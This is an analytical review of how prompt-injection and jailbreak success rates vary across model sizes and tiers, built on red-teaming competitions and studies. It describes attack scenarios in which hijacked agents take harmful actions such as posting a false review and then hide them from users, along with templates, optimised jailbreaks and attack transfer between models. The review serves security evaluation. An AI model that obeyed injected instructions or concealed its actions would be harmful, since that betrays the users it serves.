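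Training could explain Luna's first place only if it helped Luna more than Sol. A small model might learn to recognise one attacker's habits without learning to resist prompt injection in general, and so do well against GPT-Red and badly against people. This is probably the neatest explanation for the two results. However, Wallace and colleagues report results for "GPT-5.6" without separating the tiers, so there is no public evidence that Luna learned differently or received a different amount of this training.

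Extra safeguards on the public endpoints are a weaker explanation. OpenAI lists activation classifiers for Sol and Terra but not for Luna, so the two larger models may have had extra protection in Anthropic's test. But these classifiers focus on sensitive domains such as biology and cybersecurity, while many of the Gray Swan attacks aim at ordinary actions like sending money. The classifiers also can't explain the ten-percentage-point gap between Sol and Terra, since both models have them.

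The GPT-Red ranking could be partly due to chance. Sol and Luna differ by only 0.83 percentage points, and TechRepublic gives no sample sizes or margins of error. If queries were independent, a difference that small would need about 3,600 per model to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. In practice it would need more, because GPT-Red's queries within a scenario build on one another. The Gray Swan gap between Sol and Luna is harder to attribute to chance. Even if each of the 28 scenarios counted as only one independent observation, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The evidence that Luna is weaker against the Gray Swan attacks is therefore better than the evidence that it is stronger against GPT-Red.

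### Claude models change places too

Anthropic's tests of its own models show that the order of tiers can change even when one developer runs all the tests. The table gives attack success rates for the Claude 5 models with extended thinking and without additional safeguards.

| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, within 15 tries | 5.9% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Coding, per attempt | 0.31% | 0.56% | 0.45% |
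| Computer use, per attempt | 2.25% | 0.54% | 0.82% |
| Browser, per attempt | 0.93% | 3.70% | 29.7% |

The coding and computer-use tests use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which gets 200 attempts at each scenario. For coding, Shade learned its attacks on earlier models, then used them on the new ones. For computer use, it optimised its attacks directly against the test cases. The browser test uses attacks by professional red-teamers in 129 environments, with ten attempts at each.

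Sonnet 5, the smallest of the three models, did worst on the Gray Swan benchmark and in computer use but best in coding and in the browser, so larger Claude models are not always more resistant to prompt injection. Browser attacks succeeded 32 times as often against Mythos 5, from the highest tier, as against Sonnet 5. A researcher who had tested only Sonnet 5 would have badly underestimated the risk. Opus 4.8 had a similar rate to Mythos 5, at 31.5%. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 may have received training on browser attacks that Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 lacked, although Anthropic does not say so. With auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, no browser attack succeeded against any of the three Claude 5 models.

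These tests also show a limit of success rates averaged over attempts, which OpenAI reports for GPT-Red. Shade succeeded on 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 in coding and 0.54% in computer use, but it broke 13 of 40 coding scenarios at least once and only one of 14 computer-use scenarios. An attacker who needs only one success would care more about the number of scenarios broken. GPT-Red could have a higher average success rate against Sol than against Luna and still break Sol in fewer scenarios.

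Comparisons between developers depended less on the tier tested. All three Claude models had lower rates on the Gray Swan benchmark than all three GPT-5.6 models, so Anthropic would have come out ahead whichever of these models were compared. However, the comparison didn't include a Haiku model, and Anthropic had helped to build the benchmark. Opus 5 was the most robust Claude model on the benchmark in July, but Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust to date.

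### INFUSE

Outside researchers have also found that a larger model can be easier to hijack. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that do computer tasks by typing commands. It combined 40 tasks with 56 attacks hidden in files, settings and program output. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether each attack had influenced the agent's actions, and separate scripts looked for concrete traces of success, such as changed credentials. The table shows both attack success rates for seven of the models, and how often the judge found that each model completed its task when there was no attack.

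| Model | Attack success, judge | Attack success, scripts | Task completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17.6% | 15.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.2% | 18.5% | 60.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% |

Attacks succeeded three times as often on GPT-5 as on GPT-5-Nano, the smaller model in the same family. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as a legitimate part of the task and carried them out alongside the user's request. The larger Gemini 2.5 model was also more vulnerable than the smaller one, but by a smaller margin. Among open-weight models, the larger Qwen2.5 model was less robust than the smaller one, while the larger Gemma 3 model was more robust.

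GPT-5.4 belongs to a later generation, so its lower rate cannot be used to compare tiers. That rate may also be too low, because the judge tended to miss successful attacks in a check against human labels, and GPT-5.4's rate was 19.6% when measured with the scripts.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the 3.2% figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to runs that hit a spending limit and stopped early, so it is not evidence of robustness. In the scripts, the order of the two Claude models is reversed, with 11.4% for Sonnet and 8.6% for Haiku. Spending limits are especially misleading when comparing tiers, because a more expensive model reaches the limit after fewer steps. Fewer attacks on it then succeed, even if it is just as easy to hijack.

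Nguyen and colleagues plot attack success against scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and report a weak correlation of −0.28, meaning that more capable models were slightly more robust. The plot leaves out GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which they note in the caption but don't explain. Gemini 3 Flash Preview was probably left out because the main results contain only 94 attacked runs for it, but that reason doesn't apply to GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which have 1,599 each.

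GPT-5 is capable but has an above-average attack success rate, so including it would probably weaken the correlation, while including GPT-5.4 would probably strengthen it. The plot includes Sonnet 4.6 despite its truncated runs, and that model's artificially low rate probably strengthens the correlation. The plot is therefore poor evidence that capability improves robustness even slightly.

Another plot of success by task for 20 of the attacks omits the same three models and two more. Its caption implies that Nguyen and colleagues did not run these models on those attacks. But a different table in the paper gives success rates on the same 20 attacks for GPT-5.4 (15.0%) and Gemini 3 Flash Preview (53.0%). The main table gives 20.2% for that Gemini model, so a reader can't tell which figure better represents it.

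The software around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, keeping the model, task and attack the same. Only 22.4% worked again. Some decline was likely in any rerun, because the researchers had picked cases that succeeded the first time. But a failure rate measured in a simple research agent is evidently a poor estimate of the rate in a product, even for the same model.

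### When a model fails before it can obey

GPT-5-Nano may have a low attack success rate partly because it is less able to do what the attacker wants. Below a certain level of ability, called the capability floor, a model fails to carry out an attack because it cannot, rather than because it resists. OpenAI says more generally in its account of GPT-Red that a model that does less is harder to attack, but that this is not useful robustness.

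Lack of ability could explain only part of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-Nano or almost all of it, depending on how one measures ability. According to the judge, GPT-5-Nano completed 70% as many ordinary tasks as GPT-5. If its success at carrying out attacks were lower than GPT-5's 26.3% in the same proportion, its rate would be 18.5%, still far above the 8.4% that Nguyen and colleagues observed. But by a stricter measure, whether the finished work passed automated tests, GPT-5-Nano completed only 34% as many tasks, which would lower the expected rate to 8.9%.

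Other models in INFUSE show that incompetence doesn't always protect an agent. Llama 3.2 3B completed only 17.5% of its ordinary tasks, but the judge found that attacks influenced it in 29.9% of runs, the third-highest rate in the study. The scripts found concrete traces of success in only 16.2% of runs. For GPT-5, the two figures are nearly equal. Plausibly, the small Llama model often started to obey the attacker and then failed to finish. Counting only completed attacks would miss many of those runs, even though the model had not meaningfully resisted.

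Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found that models failed at an even earlier stage. They collected injections that website owners and others had placed on real pages, and asked 13 models to summarise 100 of those pages in four formats. Small models followed the injected instruction in 4.2% of runs, compared with 1.2% for large open-weight models and 0.6% for closed commercial ones.

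The format changed the results considerably. When the models received plain text, almost every run produced a usable answer, and small models obeyed the injection 8.0% of the time. When they received the full raw response from the website, they obeyed it in only 0.2% of runs across all models, but 25.8% of runs ended in an error. The raw pages were too long for some models to process, and this affected small models most. A researcher who tested only raw pages could easily mistake these errors for resistance to the injection.

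Leaving out the failed runs widens the difference between small and large models in this study, though, raising the small models' rate from 4.2% to 5.0% and the large models' from 1.2% to 1.3%. The models also came from different families, so the results show the capability floor but don't measure it between models in the same family.

It is unknown whether such a floor helped Luna against GPT-Red. Luna is less skilled than Sol at some agent tasks and might not be competent enough to complete an elaborate attack. But the Gray Swan attacks also require the agent to carry out harmful actions, and Luna did worst against them. OpenAI could check by giving each model the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, in a test environment where the action does no harm. If Luna failed at many of the goals that Sol could achieve, its lower rate against GPT-Red would be partly due to a lack of skill.

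## Red-teaming competitions that attacked several tiers

In a red-teaming competition, people win prizes for breaking models. Like GPT-Red, they can adapt their attacks to each model. Gray Swan has run two large competitions on AI agents that included more than one tier of the same family. In both, the smaller Claude models were somewhat easier to break than the larger ones.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

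*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the more recent competition. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer.

In one scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, and the attacker controls the text of an existing review that the assistant reads. The attack succeeds if the assistant posts a one-star review and tells the user it posted five stars. Most scenarios likewise required both a harmful action and its concealment. A program checked whether the agent took the action, and a language model judged whether the final reply concealed it. Seven scenarios required only the action.

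Each participant saw the models under random names, so nobody could pick a target by its reputation. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off any external filters. Unlike most real attackers, participants could read the conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which action to trigger. The success rates are therefore probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, but all the models faced the same conditions.

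Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5. A researcher who used Haiku's rate to predict Opus's would have overestimated it by a factor of 2.6. That is a large error, but rates across all 13 models differed by a factor of 17, from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The gap between Haiku and Sonnet is less certain than the gap between either model and Opus. If Haiku and Sonnet each received the average of about 21,000 attempts, and the attempts were independent, a gap of 0.3 percentage points would be nearly three standard errors. But the 50 most active participants produced about 88% of the activity, and Gray Swan removed only exact duplicates. A few people submitting variations on one working attack could account for much of the difference.

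Gray Swan also used different settings, turning extended thinking off for Opus and Sonnet but leaving it on for Haiku. Thinking may help models resist attacks. When Gray Swan later reran successful attacks on Kimi K2, they worked 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without. An effect of the same size in log-odds would raise Haiku's attack success rate to about 1.6% without thinking and widen its gap with Opus. But in the earlier competition, o3-mini did slightly worse at high reasoning effort than at its default, so thinking could also have hurt Haiku.

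The concealment rule probably accounts for more than half of Opus's lead over Haiku. Dziemian and colleagues report how often each model passed both judges: 23.7% for Opus, 37.1% for Sonnet and 41.9% for Haiku. These appear to be shares of the runs in which the model took the harmful action, since that reading fits the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 53% of 16% gives its overall success rate of 8.5%). Dividing each Claude model's overall success rate by its share gives a rough rate for the harmful action alone of 2.1% for Opus, 2.7% for Sonnet and 3.1% for Haiku. By this estimate, Haiku took harmful actions only about 1.5 times as often as Opus, and the rest of the gap arose because Opus's replies revealed the attack more often. Many injection tests count only the action, and on those Haiku might predict Opus's results better than it did in this competition.

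Haiku's results would have been a poor guide to where Opus is weakest. Opus had its highest failure rate when operating a computer (1.1%, against 0.6% with tools), whereas Haiku and Sonnet both had theirs with tools. This comparison rests on few cases, because Opus failed only about 60 times in the whole competition.

### Capability and family

Across all 13 models, more capable ones were only slightly harder to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31 (p = 0.3). GPQA scores account for about a tenth of the variation in success rates, and the true correlation could easily be zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

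Other tests of many models gave similar results. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies (2025) also said that capability explains about a tenth of the variation in jailbreak resistance. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on attacks collected from the public and found no correlation between model size and security.

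The correlation across developers can be weak even if every developer's large model is more robust than its small one, because differences in how developers train their models can outweigh the effect of size. The Claude results fit this pattern. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability.

That conclusion is plausible, but Claude was the only family in the competition with several tiers of one generation. OpenAI's two models were GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and Amazon's were Nova 1 Premier and Nova 2 Lite. Nova 2 Lite was more robust than Nova 1 Premier despite being in a lower tier, so a newer generation can matter more than a higher tier. The competition mostly shows that developers differ, which is a weaker finding than showing that models in the same family are alike.

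### Replaying the successful attacks

Gray Swan then chose 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. It ran each attack once on every model that could process it, including the model the attack had already succeeded against. The table shows how attacks from different sources fared against Opus 4.5.

| Attacks that had broken | Number of attacks | Success on Opus 4.5 |
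|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 44 | 50% or more |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 143 | 10% or less |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% for each source |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% |

Attacks transferred much more often in the other direction. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models, including Haiku and Sonnet. Attacks don't always work twice even on the same model, so these rates are about as high as one could expect. An attack that has broken Opus is probably almost as dangerous to Haiku as to Opus. But at most 14 of the 143 attacks that had broken Haiku also broke Opus.

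Some of this asymmetry is just arithmetic. Suppose that participants had tried one common pool of attacks on both models. The attacks that work on both would count towards transfer in each direction, but they would make up a smaller share of Haiku's successes, because Haiku has more of them. The expected relationship is

(Haiku's attacks that work on Opus) / (Opus's attacks that work on Haiku) = (Opus's success rate) / (Haiku's success rate)

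where the two quantities on the left are percentages of each model's successful attacks. The right-hand side is 0.5/1.3, or about 0.38. If 44–81% of Opus's attacks work on Haiku, then 17–31% of Haiku's attacks should work on Opus. The actual figure was 10% or less, so arithmetic explains only part of the asymmetry.

The rest may come from how people attack. Someone who breaks a weak model with a simple trick has no reason to look for a stronger one, so the attacks collected on that model are weaker than those the attackers could have written. Dziemian and colleagues suggest instead that attacks on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Both explanations could be true.

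CAISI, the US government centre that helped to analyse the data, also stresses in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks transferred from robust models to weaker ones but not the other way around. Gray Swan relied on this finding when it judged 95 attacks safe to release and published them. Those attacks had broken Qwen3 VL but none of the closed models.

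Replaying attacks developed on a small model against a larger sibling can therefore give false reassurance. None of the Qwen attacks worked on Opus, but participants who attacked Opus directly broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. A researcher who collected attacks on Haiku and ran them once on Opus would have the same problem. A low success rate would show that Opus resists those attacks, but little about how well it resists attacks developed against Opus itself.

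Attacks that broke Sonnet worked on Opus more often than attacks that broke any other developer's model, which could mean that models in the same family share weaknesses. But Sonnet is also fairly robust, so the attacks that broke it were probably strong. The replay can't separate these explanations.

### The Agent Red Teaming competition

Gray Swan's earlier competition, in March and April 2025, was larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people on 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attempts succeeded. The 44 target behaviours included leaking a patient's medical records and selling insulin above the legal price. Participants could attack through the chat or hide instructions in material the agent read, and they did not have to conceal the result.

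Zou and colleagues found little consistent relationship between robustness and a model's size or capability. Their main example is GPT-4.5, which they describe as about ten times the size of GPT-4o and clearly more capable, but not correspondingly harder to break. Gray Swan's leaderboard (2025) includes four pairs of related models.

| Smaller model | Success rate | Larger model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
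| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.44% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.85% |
| o3-mini | 4.23% | o3 | 2.50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.49% | Llama 3.1 405B | 5.89% |
| GPT-4o | 2.41% | GPT-4.5 | 2.58% |

The larger model resisted attacks better in three of the four pairs. Only the Claude and o3 pairs contain two models from the same generation, and these pairs have the largest gaps. Attacks succeeded 1.3 times as often on Claude 3.5 Haiku as on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same ratio as between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 in the later competition. Two results are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that Haiku's attack success rate is a reasonable first estimate of Sonnet's under this kind of attack.

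The ratio for o3-mini and o3 is 1.7, which could understate the difference. Zou and colleagues warn that o3's rate may have been inflated because it joined late, when participants had already worked out which attacks succeed. The GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 result is good evidence that a much larger model need not be more robust, but the two models belong to different generations and were trained differently.

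One attack, a template into which an attacker could paste almost any harmful request, allows a more direct comparison within a model family. Zou and colleagues report that it worked on 58% of the behaviours they tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 45% on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. It worked on 33% for both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B, which come from other developers. Pro's rate was about as far from Flash's as from theirs, so for this attack Flash predicted Pro's rate no better than either of the other developers' models did, though one template is a very small sample.

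*Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15–50% of attacks replayed from this competition transferred, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken robust models were more likely to work on other models, as in the later competition. The paper also reports high transfer between models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but those pairs are successive generations rather than tiers.

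Differences between models mattered less when attackers could try repeatedly. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them on 19 models. One attack per target behaviour succeeded for 20–60% of behaviours, depending on the model, while ten attacks per behaviour succeeded for nearly all of them on most models. In 2025, paying for a larger tier would therefore have added little protection against a persistent attacker. Later models resist such attacks much better, so this may no longer hold.

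### What a live contest adds

Zou argues that fixed tests create a false sense of security because their attacks don't adapt. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena allows a check on how much this matters, because Gray Swan attacked the same models first with live participants and then with a fixed set of attacks from the same competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the easiest model to break in the live contest. The fixed attacks succeeded on it 45% of the time, less often than on Qwen3 VL (53%) or Nova 1 Premier (51%). Participants had evidently found weaknesses in Gemini that attacks written for other models didn't exploit. Opus had the lowest attack success rate both times, so a fixed test can still identify the most robust model when its lead is clear.

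Attackers did not run out of ideas during the contest. The number of successful attacks on each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. Participants broke 13 scenarios on Opus, and might have broken others with more attempts.

The drawback of this realism is that no two models face the same attacks, because participants chose their own targets. A person who finds an attack that works on one model will naturally try it on another. An attack's "source" is therefore only a model that it broke, which may not be the model the participant wrote it for. Dziemian and colleagues caution that this reuse may inflate the transfer rates. It could also make sibling models look more alike than they are, if participants treated two models with similar replies as one target.

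The number of attempts also varied, from about 12,000 on Opus to 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. But that number doesn't account for the attackers' skill. The most widely successful template told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. It worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and all 63 attacks that used it came from one person. A model's rate could depend noticeably on whether that person spent time attacking it.

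Seven of the 22 models in the 2025 competition remain anonymous at their developers' request, so the leaderboard may contain other pairs of models from the same family that outsiders can't identify.

Smaller contests often use only one model. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and all failed, according to Willison (2026), who warns that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed. Irarrázaval guesses in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that the choice of model explains the result, and would like to test weaker models too. The contest included no smaller Claude model, so there is no way to tell whether Opus, the written rules Irarrázaval gave it or the difficulty of the setup stopped the attackers. The assistant also didn't reply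 to every email, so attackers learned less from their failures than they would have in Gray Swan's contests.

Gray Swan plans to repeat its competition every quarter with new scenarios and models (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). In October 2026 it opened a contest with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that all models on the public platform have guardrails. If these include outer filters that differ by tier, the contest will compare products rather than the underlying models. Fredrikson also said that fewer people now have both the skill and the will to attack frontier models. If so, each model's rate would depend on even fewer attackers.

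## Comparisons of open-weight models by size

Developers often release an open-weight family in five or six sizes, and outsiders can attack each one as often as they like. This allows finer comparisons by size than Gray Swan's competitions did. In some studies, larger models resist jailbreaks much better than smaller ones, while in others they do no better or do worse. Two studies from November 2026 ranked the same pairs of models in opposite orders.

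### Plain and wrapped requests

Pal sent twelve models 400 harmful requests, 80 in each of five categories such as fraud and cybercrime. Each model received every request twice, once in plain words and once inside a published jailbreak prompt ("wrapped"). An automated judge decided whether each reply complied. The table shows the success rates for eight of the models, including two closed ones from Google. B stands for billions of parameters, and the last column gives the rise in log-odds from plain to wrapped.

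| Model | Plain | Wrapped | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 2.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 2.39 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 2.06 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 2.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 2.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8% | 9.4% | 1.73 |

The small models' attack success rates are poor estimates of the large models'. Requests wrapped in a jailbreak succeeded four times as often on the 7B Qwen model as on the 72B one. But the jailbreaks shifted the log-odds of success by a similar amount on all twelve models, between 1.7 and 2.9. The models also ranked in almost the same order with and without the jailbreaks (a rank correlation of 0.96).

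The weakest categories were less consistent. On ten of the twelve models, wrapped requests about cybercrime and fraud each succeeded more often than those about misinformation or chemical and biological weapons. The 72B Qwen model was one of the two exceptions, although the 7B Qwen model fitted the pattern clearly, with success rates of 76% for fraud and about 25% for weapons. This difference may be noise, since the 72B model's 12.6% success rate amounts to only about ten successes per category.

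### Predicting the large model's rate

The similar shifts suggest a cheap way to estimate how a large model will respond to jailbreaks. A researcher measures the large model's failure rate on plain requests, measures the effect of the jailbreaks on a small sibling, and adds the two in log-odds. For the 7B and 72B Qwen models, the calculation is

ln(0.018 / 0.982) + 2.39 = −4.00 + 2.39 = −1.61

1 / (1 + e^1.61) ≈ 17%

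The 72B model's measured failure rate under jailbreaks was 12.6%. Adding the 7B model's rise of 42.4 percentage points to the 72B model's plain rate would instead have predicted 44%. A third method assumes that jailbreaks multiply both models' failure rates by the same factor. That factor was 5.8 for the 7B model, which predicts a rate of 10% for the 72B model. The same three methods can be applied to the other pairs in Pal's data.

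| Prediction | Same rise in points | Same ratio | Same log-odds shift | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B to 72B | 61% | 11% | 25% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to 72B | 44% | 10% | 17% | 12.6% |
| Llama 1B to 70B | 53% | 14% | 26% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3B to 70B | 47% | 17% | 26% | 17.4% |
| Gemini Flash to Pro | 13% | 12% | 12% | 9.4% |

The percentage-point method is clearly the least accurate. In all five cases, the log-odds method overestimated the large model's rate, and the simple ratio was at least as accurate. Ratios become unreliable at high starting rates, but the large models' starting rates are too low for that to matter here.

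The ratio's advantage may not be real, though. Pal gives an example in which the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes. Correcting the Qwen figures for these assumed errors raises the 72B model's wrapped rate slightly, to 13%. The log-odds method would then predict 11% from the 7B model, and the ratio only 6%. A false-positive rate of 1% has this much effect because it would account for more than half of the successes counted for the 72B model on plain prompts.

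The prediction is also uncertain because the 72B model failed only about seven of the 400 plain requests. Its true failure rate on plain requests could reasonably be anywhere from 0.9% to 3.6%, which would put the log-odds prediction anywhere from 9% to 29%. A researcher using this method should use most of the large model's test runs on plain requests, because that rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Pal's shifts are also averages over many jailbreaks, and the study doesn't test whether any single jailbreak has the same effect on a small model as on a large one.

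### What else changed with size

Pal ran the models below 8B locally, compressed to four bits, and reached the larger open-weight models through hosting companies, which may add their own filters. Most of the apparent benefit of size appears where the method of running the models also changed. In log-odds, the wrapped rate for Qwen fell by 0.8 between 0.5B and 7B and by 2.0 between 7B and 72B. For Llama, it fell by 0.5 between 1B and 3B and by 1.7 between 3B and 70B. The Llama comparison also mixes two generations of models.

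Among the hosted models, only the two Gemini models belong to the same family, and Pal accessed both in the same way, with the same default settings. Their wrapped rates differ by four percentage points, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in thirteen if the replies were independent. Google doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so the small gap could mean that size matters less than the Qwen and Llama results suggest, or only that Flash and Pro are closer in size than the models compared in those families.

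The judge was also less reliable on the small models. Pal had a person check a tenth of the replies and measured how closely the person and the judge agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.91 for the 72B Qwen model and 0.71 for the 0.5B one, which gave many muddled replies. Pal then subtracted the share of muddled replies from each success rate. This cut the 0.5B model's rate from 70.8% to 39.7%, the 7B model's to 38.9% and the 72B model's to 11.2%. The two smaller models now had nearly the same rate, but both rates were still well above the 72B model's.

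Microsoft's 3.8B model, Phi-3.5-mini, had a wrapped rate of 25.4%, less than half that of the 3B Llama model, so size alone is not a reliable measure of safety. Pal compared the internal activity of Phi and the 0.5B Qwen model when they refused and when they complied. Jailbreaks reduced the separation between the two states by about 41% in Phi and 77% in Qwen, leaving almost none in Qwen. Very small models may represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests so weakly that a long, distracting prompt erases it. But Phi is from a different family as well as being nearly eight times larger, so differences in training could equally explain the result.

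### A peak at middle sizes

In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger attack and found a different pattern. They fine-tuned a language model to write jailbreak prompts, then optimised those prompts against each open-weight target. The optimiser adjusts the numbers the target uses to represent the prompt, making the start of a compliant answer more likely and the start of a refusal less likely. The researchers then converted the result back into text and tested it on the same model. The table shows average success rates for two versions of this optimisation and the log-odds shifts calculated from those rates.

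| Model | Before optimisation | After optimisation | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6.4% | 17.8% | 1.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.8% | 38.4% | 1.13 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.4% | 57.8% | 1.56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2% | 29.8% | 1.12 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.2% | 33.0% | 1.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.8% | 50.6% | 1.49 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.4% | 60.0% | 2.03 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 9.5% | 20.1% | 0.87 |

In both families, the middle-sized models were easiest to break. The rate for the newer Qwen3.5 family also peaked at a middle size, 9B. Llama's rate instead rose with size, from 25.2% at 1B to 57.8% at 11B, the largest Llama model in the study.

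These results contradict Pal's findings for the same small models. Pal found the 0.5B Qwen model more vulnerable than the 7B one, and the 1B Llama model more vulnerable than the 3B one. In *JailBound*, the smaller model of each pair was less vulnerable, even before optimisation. Neither study alone is therefore enough to show which way vulnerability changes with size.

Using log-odds again gives some accurate predictions where raw rates are misleading. Adding the 1B Gemma model's log-odds shift to the 27B model's starting rate predicts 31% after optimisation, close to the measured 29.8%. The 12B model's shift predicts 40%, which is less accurate but still closer than the 12B model's raw rate of 57.8%. The method fails for Qwen2.5, where the 14B model's shift predicts about 45% for the 32B model, more than twice the measured 20.1%.

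The capability floor may explain the low rates among the smallest models, since a 1B model may not understand an elaborate prompt well enough to be misled by it. Wu, Wang and colleagues mention a similar hypothesis, but they did not test it and warn against reading a specific threshold into their results.

The low rate for the 32B Qwen model is harder to accept. Attacks optimised on the 14B model had a transfer success rate of 56.5% on the 32B model, compared with 20.1% for attacks optimised on the 32B model itself. Even if the 56.5% counts only attacks that had worked on the 14B model, about 34% of all the attacks would have transferred, still above 20.1%. The search must have worked poorly on the 32B model, so the 20.1% reflects the optimiser's weakness more than the model's resistance. The 14B model's high rate may also be partly an artefact. The researchers built their prompt writer from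 Qwen2.5 14B and compared search methods on that model, so the attack could suit it unusually well.

The rates before optimisation are more comparable to Pal's test, because every model received the same prompts. Between the most vulnerable middle-sized model and the largest one, these rates fell by about two-thirds in the Qwen3.5 family, roughly half in Gemma 3 and somewhat less than half in Qwen2.5. They also fell in the Yi family, from 33.8% at 6B to 18.5% at 34B, but rose slightly in the older Vicuna family, from 41.2% at 13B to 42.8% at 33B. These results support Pal's finding that large models in recent families resist fixed jailbreaks better, but not the idea that the smallest models are the most vulnerable.

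### Families where size did not help

The best-known result on model size comes from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. It found no correlation between size and robustness within six families whose models ranged from 7B to 70B. For example, the suffix-search attack GCG succeeded 31.8% of the time on Llama 2 7B and 30.2% on the 13B version. Differences between families were much larger. GCG succeeded only 5.9% of the time on a 7B model trained specifically to resist such attacks, which is good evidence that training can outweigh a modest difference in size.

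The models in *HarmBench* are old, but some newer tests also show little effect of size. *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an attack that bundles a harmful request with other tasks. The attack eventually succeeded on 99% of targets for the 1.7B Qwen3 model, 96% for the 4B model and 97% for the 8B model. These rates are so high that the test could show little difference between sizes. The comparison with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of the 4B model with different post-training, is more informative, because the attack succeeded on only 73% of targets for that model. The paper concludes that post-training matters more than size between 1.7B and 8B.

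*SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older models in conversations of several turns, including pairs from the Llama 2 and Phi-3 families, and likewise found no clear trend with size. Llama 2 was the safest family, though it also refused most often.

*Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026), a study of AI systems that assess safety notices for pilots, found a similar result for prompt injection. Attacks succeeded almost equally often on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (57.1%) and gpt-oss-120b (56.7%). With about 145 attempts on each model, however, the data are compatible with a true difference of up to ten percentage points in either direction. The test also had no matched control without an attack, so some of the counted successes could be ordinary mistakes.

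Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five distilled DeepSeek models in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* and found that attacks became more successful as model size increased.

| Model size | Plain request | GCG | Persuasive rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 34.4% | 33.4% | 15.9% |
| 7B | 40.9% | 43.1% | 20.6% |
| 8B | 41.6% | 44.7% | 18.4% |
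| 14B | 41.6% | 35.9% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 40.0% | 55.3% | 19.4% |

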